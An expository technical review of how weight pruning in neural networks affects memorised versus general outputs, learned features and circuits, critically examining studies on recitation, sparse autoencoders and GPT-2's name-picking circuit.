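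*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) controls for the unpruned model's accuracy by examining 28 programming problems that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on every attempt. The researchers divided the problems into two equal groups by the length of the model's original responses, then pruned its MLP layers by 30 percent. The pruned model's success rate was 65.0 percent on the problems with shorter responses and 29.9 percent on those with longer ones, though it still solved every problem in the second group at least once in 512 attempts.

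With only 14 problems in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the same group did worse at every pruning level from 5 to 50 percent. Longer responses might involve harder reasoning, or they might give the model more chances to make a mistake. Either way, a model can be equally reliable on two groups of problems before pruning and much less reliable on one of them afterwards, so a single prunability score for a language model would depend heavily on the text used to measure it.

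One direct test would be to train many small language models repeatedly on limited text, which would create measurable generalisation gaps. Researchers could vary the amount of text, the number of passes and the weight decay, while keeping dropout fixed. They could then prune each model without retraining and check whether prunability predicts the model's generalisation gap better than the summed training loss does.

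## Whether memorised outputs change before general ones

A network can give an answer because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorised that particular answer. Thousands of training examples shape the weights behind a rule such as addition, and the network may hold several copies of the computation, whereas a wrong label for a single photograph shapes the weights only when that photograph comes up in training. This suggests the hypothesis that pruning changes memorised outputs before outputs that depend on a general rule.

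Memorised outputs may instead change later than general ones, because language models are unusually confident when they recite memorised text, and a wide logit margin makes an output less likely to change. The hypothesis that memorised outputs change first would be wrong if both kinds declined together or if the memorised ones lasted longer. A drop in recitation would not support the hypothesis if it occurred only in models that had become bad at predicting all text, since those models would be unable to recite anyway.

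### Images that pruned classifiers label differently

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 dense networks, and 30 more at each of several sparsities, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the label that each group of 30 predicted most often. They called the image a pruning-identified exemplar if the dense and pruned groups' labels differed, whether or not either label was correct.

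At 90 percent sparsity, average accuracy fell only from 76.7 to 72.6 percent, but about 10 percent of the test images met the definition. Even a dense network labelled just 39.8 percent of these images correctly, compared with 81.2 percent of the others. Volunteers then described 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected.

| Property of the image | Affected images | Other images |
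|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or impossible to infer from the image | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Class very similar to other classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract depiction | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blur, overlaid text or similar corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

In a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair, people with uncommon attributes also appeared unusually often among the affected images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that dense networks use most of their extra weights for such cases.

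This is only indirect evidence about memorisation. The images came from the test set, so the networks had not memorised their labels. The researchers also pruned gradually during training, so the results don't show which outputs change when a fully trained network is pruned.

Some of the affected images may also meet the definition by chance. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65 percent, yet 2,019 images met the definition, compared with 1,819 at 30 percent sparsity and 2,193 at 50 percent. When the networks are split almost evenly on an image, the most common label can easily differ between any two groups of 30. Chance is a less likely explanation for most of the 5,136 images at 90 percent sparsity. Comparing two groups of dense networks would show how many images to expect without pruning.

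### Separate neurons for a rule and its exceptions

A more direct test requires knowing which answers a network has memorised. Researchers can give some training examples random labels, which no rule can predict. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, did this with addition modulo 97, in which totals wrap around to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 13. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 possible sums and gave 35 percent of those random answers.

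Networks trained on this task often show grokking. They fit the training data early but fail on new sums until much later in training, when their accuracy on those sums suddenly rises. Tan and Huang (2023) found in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* that the loss also becomes steadily less sharp during training.

Without weight decay or dropout, the network that Doshi and colleagues trained reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on new sums while still giving the random answers it had memorised. To find out which neurons did which job, they used a known solution to the task. In that solution, each neuron's weights form a wave across the 97 possible numbers. This turns adding numbers into adding angles, which wrap around automatically. They scored how closely a set of weights matches a single wave by

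IPR = Σ_f s_f²

where s_f is the share of the weights' squared size at frequency f after a Fourier transform. IPR, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if all the weight is at one frequency and 1/97 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Each neuron's score is the average for the three sets of weights attached to it.

The researchers then removed neurons one at a time without retraining. When they started with the least wave-like neurons, the network stopped giving its memorised answers but remained accurate on new sums. Its training accuracy settled at about 65 percent, the share of training examples with correct labels. When they started with the most wave-like neurons, the network stopped applying the rule but kept giving the memorised wrong answers.

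The rule and its exceptions therefore depended on largely separate neurons. But this doesn't show that memorised answers are more fragile, because the experimenters decided which neurons to remove first. Removing neurons at random would be a fairer test. The rule might last longer in that test, because it needs only 49 frequencies and 500 neurons leave room for about ten copies of each. Doshi and colleagues use this redundancy to explain why training with dropout favours the rule. With enough dropout or weight decay, wave-like neurons almost entirely replaced the memorising ones, and the network gave correct answers even to training examples with wrong labels.

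### Removing directions that few examples use

For most tasks, nobody knows in advance what the general solution looks like inside a network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation using the curvature of the loss, which they approximated with the Fisher information. They removed directions (patterns of change across a whole weight matrix) instead of individual weights.

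A memorised example can make the loss curve sharply in some direction, but that direction usually matters little for other examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every example. The averages are 0.01 and 1. Low average curvature can therefore be a sign that few examples use a direction. For each MLP weight matrix W that they edited, the procedure was:

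1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model, recording the inputs a to the matrix and the gradients g at its outputs.
2. Average aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix G. Together they approximate the Fisher information for W.
3. Find the eigenvectors v_j of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and the eigenvectors u_i of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. Each pair gives a direction u_i v_jᵀ with curvature λ_i μ_j.
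4. Write W as a sum of these directions, with coefficients C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.
5. Keep the directions with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.

This edit prunes in rotated coordinates, so few individual weights become exactly zero. Optimal Brain Damage would rank each direction by ½ λ_i μ_j C_ij², but this edit ignores the size of the coefficient C_ij. It can therefore remove large components, so it isn't designed to change the outputs as little as possible.

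Merullo and colleagues applied the method to three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. They compared it with removing the smallest singular values, which requires only the weights, and with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask to suppress a given set of memorised passages.

| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
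|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The edited models have similar perplexities, so comparing them is reasonably fair. The curvature method suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet, which had not been trained on them. But removing small singular values worked about as well, so these results don't show that curvature is especially good at finding memorised text. Curvature did do better on the quotations in the 1-billion-parameter model, at 27.7 against 39.6 percent. All three edits also raised perplexity by about a fifth, and there was no random edit with the same perplexity for comparison, so the results don't show how much recitation would fall from general damage alone.

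The effect on other tasks is more informative. The table shows how much of the dense model's score survived the curvature edit.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Most of this fits the hypothesis, because many inputs use the same reasoning steps, while a fact concerns one person or place. Accuracy also fell more on less common facts. It dropped by 78 percent relative to the dense model on the names of companies' chief executives, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

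Arithmetic is harder to explain, because the rules of addition apply to every sum. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the dense model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model might have memorised sums, or that exact calculation might need directions that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, a fragile ability is one that relies on rarely used directions, and not necessarily one that is memorised.

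Their image experiment gives cleaner evidence. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10 percent of the images, then removed low-curvature directions from its first and last layers. Among the randomly labelled images, the share given their memorised labels fell from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, while the share given their true labels rose from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, so general damage can't explain the result. However, the researchers chose which layers to edit by testing edits on examples they knew were memorised.

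Whether memorised outputs change before general ones depends heavily on the layer. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about 45 high-curvature directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images was below 30 percent. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions.

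The data used to measure curvature also matter. Bernstein and colleagues trained another classifier with wrong labels on 10 percent of the photographs. Across the whole network, high-curvature directions favoured the true task when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but this pattern no longer held when they included the mislabelled ones. An experimenter can exclude mislabelled images only by already knowing which labels are wrong.

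Bernstein and colleagues also worked out a simple case exactly. Suppose each of n training examples has r informative features and d random ones, which identify the example like a barcode but don't help to predict the correct answer. A linear model fitted to noisy labels uses the barcode features to memorise the noise. Deleting their weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled data by

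σ² · d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 200 barcode features, the reduction is about 0.25σ².

This assumes the experimenter knows which features are barcodes. If the experimenter must find them from the variance of the data, a weak informative feature can get mixed up with them. With the same numbers, an informative feature needs about 1.45 times the variance of a barcode feature to stand out. Removing low-variance directions can therefore remove weak but real knowledge along with memorised noise, which may have happened to the rarer facts in OLMo 2.

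### Recitation at matched perplexity

Counting how many passages a pruned model recites can be misleading without a measure of general damage. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose the heads either at random or by training an on-off switch for each one, with a penalty if the loss on encyclopaedia text rose. They gave the pruned model the first 32 tokens of each memorised passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly.

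| GPT-2-XL | Passages recited | Perplexity on encyclopaedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| Random heads removed | 330 | 146.82 |
| Selected heads removed | 473 | 9.16 |

Random removal reduced recitation the most, but with a perplexity of 147 the model could barely predict ordinary text either. The count of 330 is also doubtful, because the paper gives identical recitation counts for the random removal of 558 heads. Removing the selected heads is better evidence, because it reduced recitation by 91.5 percent while perplexity improved. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing selected heads reduced recitation from 20,000 passages to 3,500 and perplexity from 6.90 to 6.73. Removing the same number at random left more passages recited, 4,751, and raised perplexity to 17.20.

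Even this comparison doesn't fully control for the models' general ability. The researchers trained the switches on encyclopaedia text, but the memorised passages came from a much broader collection. Removing the selected heads might have specialised the models in encyclopaedia articles and made them worse at other text. Perplexity on unmemorised passages from the broader collection would be a better control.

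Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that pruning the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reduced the average gap between the top two tokens' logits from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on others. This suggests that memorised predictions were more sensitive to pruning, despite their wide margins. But margins measure confidence, not accuracy, so the small change on other passages doesn't prove that those predictions stayed equally good.

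Exact matching also makes recitation look fragile, because a long passage, like a long solution, gives the model more chances to make an error. If pruning changed each token independently with 2 percent probability, only 52 percent of 32-token passages (0.98³²) would be unchanged, even if memorised tokens were no more likely to change than others.

This affects the main measure in Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, a study of quantization that measured both recitation and perplexity. Storing the weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in four bits preserved 72 percent of its recitations, while perplexity on text like its training data rose from 7.58 to 7.90. Sasi compares the two changes using

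selectivity = log(share of recitations kept) / log(old perplexity / new perplexity)

A selectivity above 1 is meant to show that memorised text disappears faster than general ability, but it is not good evidence of this because it depends on passage length. With the same error rate per token, doubling the length of the passages would double the selectivity. Here it is 8.0, with a numerator that covers 32 tokens and a denominator that covers one. Dividing the numerator by 32 gives a ratio of about 0.25, though this comparison is also imperfect because a failed match is different from a rise in loss.

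Sasi's more practical conclusion, that compression doesn't reliably remove memorised text, is well supported for this model. The claim that more text survives in larger models has weaker support. Four-bit storage preserved 39 percent of recitations in the model with 160 million parameters, 27 percent in the one with 410 million and 72 percent in the one with 1 billion, but it also damaged the largest model's general predictions much less.

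*Pruning as a Defense* by Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) is the closest test of ordinary weight pruning. It used magnitude pruning on Pythia models. The unpruned 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 2.2 percent of 5,000 training passages and had a perplexity of 7.42. Pruning all its linear layers reduced the share of passages reproduced to 1.4 percent and raised perplexity to 8.20. Pruning only the attention layers reduced the share to 0.8 percent but raised perplexity to 10.79. The larger drop in memorised passages may therefore just reflect greater general damage.

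Two of the pruned 6.9-billion-parameter models had almost equal perplexities, 9.02 and 9.00. Pruning across the whole model left recitation at 0.9 percent, while pruning only the last quarter of the layers left it at 0.7 percent, a difference of about ten passages. The baseline is also unreliable. In the 410-million-parameter results, the unpruned model recited about 1.5 percent of passages in the comparison with light pruning but 0.5 percent in the comparison with heavier pruning.

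A better experiment would prune one copy of a model and add random noise to another until both had the same perplexity on unmemorised text from the training collection. It would then use teacher forcing to compare memorised tokens with other tokens that the dense model had predicted just as confidently. This would separate the effects of memorisation from those of confidence, passage length and general damage. None of these studies used all these controls.

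### When memorised text relies on general abilities

Random labels and random strings may be unusually easy to separate from the rest of what a network has learned. To test this, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small language models on 20,000 simple children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In another version, the repeated passages included strings of random tokens. They then used two methods to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated text.

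Removing memorised natural stories damaged predictions on new stories more than removing memorised random strings did. The loss on repeated and new stories had also fallen together during training, so there was no stage at which the model learned only to recite. Ordinary memorised text therefore seems to use some of the same components as general language ability, which is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis.

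Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not converge to a solution that stores memorised text in its own separate features. This is because training favours small weights, and reusing features that the network already uses for other text keeps the weights smaller.

They also tried to force memorisation and general ability into separate neurons by letting repeated stories update only certain neurons and other stories update the rest. The model learned less well, and removing the memorisation neurons still hurt its predictions on new stories because the other neurons had come to depend on them. A different training method worked better. It gave each repeated passage its own set of neurons but let every passage update a shared set. Removing the passage-specific neurons then closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text,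 while general performance matched that of ordinary training. Memorised text can therefore be made easier to remove, but ordinary training may not do this.

Earlier results on language models are mixed. According to a review in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), one team found that reciting a passage depends on many triggers in the prompt and on general language ability, while another switched off attention blocks in the highest layers and reduced recitation without hurting performance.

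Memorised answers can depend on a general rule even when they are random and wrong. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on four-digit addition with 5 percent of the answers wrong. The model first gave the correct answers to the mislabelled sums and only later learned the wrong ones. After it had memorised them, the researchers could still read the correct first digit from an intermediate layer about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for the memorised digit. The memorised digit overtook the correct one only at the final layer.

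In another task, models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The general method is to identify the mentor first, but a model could memorise a wrong answer without this step. Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the model's hidden states. This made the memorised wrong answers less likely, but harmed correct answers to new questions even more. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts, because the intervention targeted a step in the general method.

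These results suggest that some memorised answers come from a general computation plus a correction. Removing the correction would restore the general answer, as happened with many of the mislabelled images in the vision transformer. Removing the general computation would damage both the general and the memorised answers. But in the modular addition network, the memorised answers survived without the rule, so the order in which outputs fail depends on both the network and the weights removed.

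### Memorised images that remain after pruning

A memorised output can disappear even though the weights still contain the information needed to produce it. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model that can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. They tested two methods that prune weights linked to memorised images. NeMo removes selected neurons, and an adapted version of Wanda removes the weights that respond most strongly to a memorised caption.

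| Model | Memorised images reproduced from original captions | Reproduced from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 98% | not reported |
| Pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with the Wanda variant | 0% | 72% |

When the pruned models were prompted with the original captions, pruning seemed to have removed most or all of the memorised images. But when the researchers searched for other inputs, the pruned models reproduced most of those images again. The same search did not make the dense model reproduce images it had not memorised, so the search was probably not supplying the images. The pruning methods also selected different weights for the same image, which is further evidence against each image being stored in a single place.

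Pruning had mostly broken the link between the caption and the image. Recitation tests of language models may have the same weakness, because they usually use one fixed prompt per passage. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that longer prompts or other ways of generating text might still recover passages that their pruned models no longer recite.

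## What pruning does to features and circuits behind the outputs

A pruned model can give nearly the same outputs as the dense model while computing them differently, so findings about the dense model's internals may not hold for the pruned copy.

### How much the outputs reveal about the last layer

At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, the last of these lists is the final hidden state, which determines the logits. If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, under fairly mild conditions an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the probabilities are only close.

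A small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their hidden states are similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes pairs of models whose KL divergence approaches zero although no linear map relates their hidden states. This can happen when the hidden states differ in ways that affect only extremely improbable tokens. The squared distance between the two models' logits, after subtracting the mean from each set, counts every token equally. If this distance is small enough, the hidden states must be similar. In the four-token example, the distance is 0.26 and the KL divergence is 0.054.

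KL divergence does put a limit on the logit distance, but the limit is very loose:

squared logit distance ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

where τ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats would allow a squared logit distance of more than 200,000.

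A pruned model should do much better than this worst case because it starts from the dense model's weights. Wanda and SparseGPT normally don't prune the output matrix, so the whole logit shift comes from a change in the final hidden state. But even a tiny logit shift doesn't show how the earlier layers computed that state.

Researchers can compare activations in earlier layers directly, for example with cosine similarity. He and colleagues found that it stayed high for most hidden states when they removed single layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It is 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

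### Matching features before and after pruning

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions in the activations that ideally correspond to one thing each. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to find them. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to reconstruct x as x̂. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few features active. For example, the autoencoder might reconstruct the activations for "Paris" as 3 times a direction for capital cities plus 2 times a direction for France.

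In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of each of three small language models, before and after pruning. They did not retrain the pruned models. For Gemma 3, each autoencoder had 9,216 features, with 64 active on any token. They counted a dense model's feature as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

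| Model and sparsity | Dense perplexity | Magnitude: features surviving | Magnitude: perplexity | Wanda: features surviving | Wanda: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 64.2 | 52.1% | 333 | 66.9% | 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 410 | 21.3% | 2,359 | 79.4% | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 17.7 | 51.1% | 2,583 | 71.1% | 53.1 |

More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning in all three models. This is plausible, because Wanda takes account of how large each weight's input is. In Gemma 3, though, Wanda left the model much worse at predicting text. The same was true at 20 and 40 percent sparsity, although the paper describes Wanda as consistently better. Surviving features are therefore no guarantee of stable outputs. (Borobia and colleagues suspect that Gemma 2's very high dense perplexity comes from the short contexts they used.)

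The most surprising result from Borobia and colleagues is that rare features often survived pruning better than frequent ones. They sorted the dense model's features into five groups by how often each was active. After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0 percent of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6 percent of the most frequent group. In 11 of 17 experiments, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. They suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because these depend on weights that many features share, while rare features depend on more specialised weights.

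A simpler explanation for the 67 percent match between dense and pruned models may be that their autoencoders started from the same random seed. The comparisons used seed 0, apparently for both models. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds matched on only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of their features. Pruning can hardly improve on that match, so the 67 percent figure must depend heavily on the shared seed.

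The shared seed could also make rare features appear to survive pruning. In this kind of autoencoder, a training example mainly adjusts the directions of the features that are active on it, so a rare feature may stay closer to its random starting direction. Two autoencoders that start from the same directions could therefore have closely matching rare features even if pruning had greatly changed the model. Borobia and colleagues argue that the matches are genuine because they far exceed the match between seeds, but their comparison of dense and pruned features keeps the seed fixed. Matching dense and pruned features across different seeds would be a fairer test, although it might leave few matches to study. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related problem with limited training, where reconstruction can appear to have converged while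 feature directions still differ greatly between seeds.

### Does survival predict causal importance?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's outputs. They removed the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the resulting KL divergence in the model's next-token predictions. In dense Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 nats for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The largest difference in any model was 1.2 percent. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

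However, 0.7 nats is an implausibly large effect for removing one of 9,216 features, especially since most features are inactive on most tokens. The autoencoder's reconstruction error is a likelier cause. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which left about 37 percent of the variance unexplained. That replacement would change the outputs even if no feature were removed. If they compared the result with the unmodified model, as their description suggests, every measurement would include the same large error, which could hide real differences between features.

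The conclusion may still be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. A better baseline would be the model with the full reconstruction inserted, so that the only difference is the missing feature. Measuring the effect only where the feature is active would also help.

### Reusing the dense model's autoencoder

Training a good autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers may want to reuse the dense model's autoencoder on the pruned model. This also avoids having to match features across seeds. Borobia and colleagues tested this approach with an official autoencoder for Gemma 3. The autoencoder left 1.1 percent of the variance unexplained in the dense model and 2.4 percent after Wanda had removed half the weights, compared with 7.7 percent after magnitude pruning. They recommend reusing such autoencoders at up to 50 percent sparsity. But the Wanda-pruned model had a perplexity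 of 34,020, which means it could no longer predict text even though the autoencoder still reconstructed its activations accurately.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why the pruning rule matters when the autoencoder stays fixed. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, it changes the layer's output by ΔW·x on input x. The average squared size of this change is the perturbation energy,

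ε² = E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. They prove that the autoencoder's expected error after pruning has an upper limit that rises with ε². In the earlier example of a neuron that computes 0.1·x₁ + 1·x₂, with typical inputs of 100 and 1, removing the smaller weight gives an energy of 100, while removing the larger one gives only 1. Magnitude pruning ignores Σ, Wanda uses only its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses the whole matrix.

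Half the weights of four models were pruned, and existing autoencoders were tested on the pruned models without being retrained. The table shows averages for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version of the model | KL score | Removing a false association | Selective effect on one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
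| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

The KL score measures how closely the model's outputs match the originals when the reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means as much change as setting the activations to zero. The next column is for a classifier that has learned a false association, such as predicting a person's profession from their gender. It shows how much of the association disappears when the researchers remove the gender features. The last column shows whether removing one concept's features affects that concept more than others.

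After magnitude pruning, the KL score fell by about 2.5 percent, while the intervention scores fell by 57 and 79 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a pruned model's activations well enough to preserve its outputs even though removing individual features no longer has the expected effect. The KL score fell so little partly because it divides by the damage from zeroing the activations. If zeroing causes 10 nats of divergence, the drop from 0.989 to 0.964 means the divergence more than tripled, from 0.11 to 0.36 nats.

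The theory explains the advantage over magnitude pruning, but it also predicts that SparseGPT will beat Wanda, and Wanda did better on most measures. Gupte and colleagues describe the middle layers as the most vulnerable. For magnitude pruning, the false-association test clearly shows this, with late layers losing only 18 percent, but the concept score fell slightly more in late layers than in middle ones. The middle layers also had the lowest perturbation energy of their own, so damage from earlier layers must matter too.

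Both studies support using Wanda over magnitude pruning for reusing an autoencoder, but even with Wanda it is important to test interventions as well as reconstruction. A fixed autoencoder can't show whether pruning destroyed a feature or only changed its direction. Neither study isolates cases where the outputs stayed stable. In the second study, Gemma 2 had a perplexity of 212 after pruning with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT, so even these copies were poor language models.

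### The name-picking circuit in GPT-2

Circuits provide a more specific test because researchers already know what some of their components do. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 small predict "Mary" in the earlier sentence about Mary and John going to the store. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name-mover heads lower that name's score, and backup name-mover heads compensate when the main name-mover heads are missing.

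Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to the answer. Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the logits are a linear function of the final hidden state if we hold the final normalisation step fixed. We can therefore split the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" into one contribution per component.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used this method on 12 pruned copies of GPT-2 small. They removed 30, 50 or 70 percent of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random, and did not retrain the copies. These are the results at 30 percent.

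| Removed from GPT-2 | Accuracy on names | Mary minus John logit | Perplexity | CKA with dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 | 1 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 | 0.698 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 | 0.825 |
| Heads, by magnitude | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 | 0.941 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 | 0.801 |

The copy with 17.7 percent accuracy still has all 26 heads, but it usually picks the wrong name. Its lower perplexity makes it look less damaged than either randomly pruned copy. Its logit difference splits into the following parts, where "everything else" is the total minus the named groups.

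| Components | Dense | 30% of neurons removed by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |
| Everything else | +0.65 | −1.42 |
| Total | +2.94 | −2.48 |

The name movers still copy a name, but it is now usually "John". One gives 65 percent of its attention to "John" and only 5 percent to "Mary". The negative name movers appear to suppress "John" for the same reason, so their contribution now favours "Mary". This change of sign helps the correct answer, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat it as further harm. More than half of the final preference for "John" comes from components outside these four groups, so the reversed heads account for only part of the failure.

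### Problems with the GPT-2 result

The paper contradicts itself about which neurons were pruned. Its methods section describes removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, but it attributes the model's failure to the removal of the largest neurons, which encoded names and positions. If the methods section is right, the failure needs a different explanation.

Most of the damage may have been in the first layers. The magnitude rule ranked neurons across the whole network, so it could have removed far more from some layers than from others, while random pruning removed the same share from each. An autoencoder trained on dense GPT-2 had a relative error of 0.44 at layer 1 before pruning, 0.69 after random neuron pruning and 155.87 after magnitude neuron pruning. Wang and colleagues had already found that knocking out the first MLP layer alone reverses the preferred name, while the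 model still does well when any other single MLP layer is knocked out. The wrong answers might therefore come from heavy damage to one layer and have little to do with neuron size. Counting the removed neurons in each layer would test this.

The perplexity comparison with random head removal is also fragile because the study used one random seed. Removing 30 percent of the heads at random gave a perplexity of 140.10, and removing 50 percent gave 140.65, so which heads are removed probably matters more than how many. A different seed might well have reversed that ranking. The two types of pruning also remove different numbers of weights, since GPT-2's MLP layers contain about twice as many weights as its attention layers.

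The output measures detected the failure in this case. Perplexity rose more than sixfold, and the 17.7 percent accuracy indicates a systematic preference for the wrong name, since guessing between the two would give about 50 percent. This copy also had the lowest CKA of the four pruned at 30 percent. Perplexity showed that the three least accurate copies at 30 percent were all badly damaged, but it ranked them in exactly the reverse order of how much accuracy they had lost on names.

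Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the test with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose an ending above 32. Accuracy fell from 94.0 to 0.2 percent with 30 percent of neurons removed by magnitude, and to 66.1 percent with heads removed. Neuron pruning therefore damages more than the model's handling of names, but both tests used the same pruned copies of the same small model. The experiment does show that intact heads can produce the wrong answer when their inputs are damaged, so checking that a circuit's components are still present isn't enough to show that the circuit still works.

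### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a missing component, is better evidence that outputs can stay steady while the computation changes. Researchers measure it by comparing how much a component directly adds to a logit, called its direct effect, with how much that logit changes in total when the component is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3.

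McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, which removes the information about the current prompt without setting the activations to zero. When they did this to a middle attention layer, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, so this self-repair doesn't require training with parts missing.

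The network also partly compensates when name-picking heads are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the three name movers in GPT-2 small are missing, two negative heads account for 39 percent of the repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta and colleagues removed the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name in the larger GPT-2 XL. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from reduced suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and most of the remainder from the final normalisation. When they removed more heads, the lost contributions exceeded the model's original margin, but it still preferred the correct name on average.

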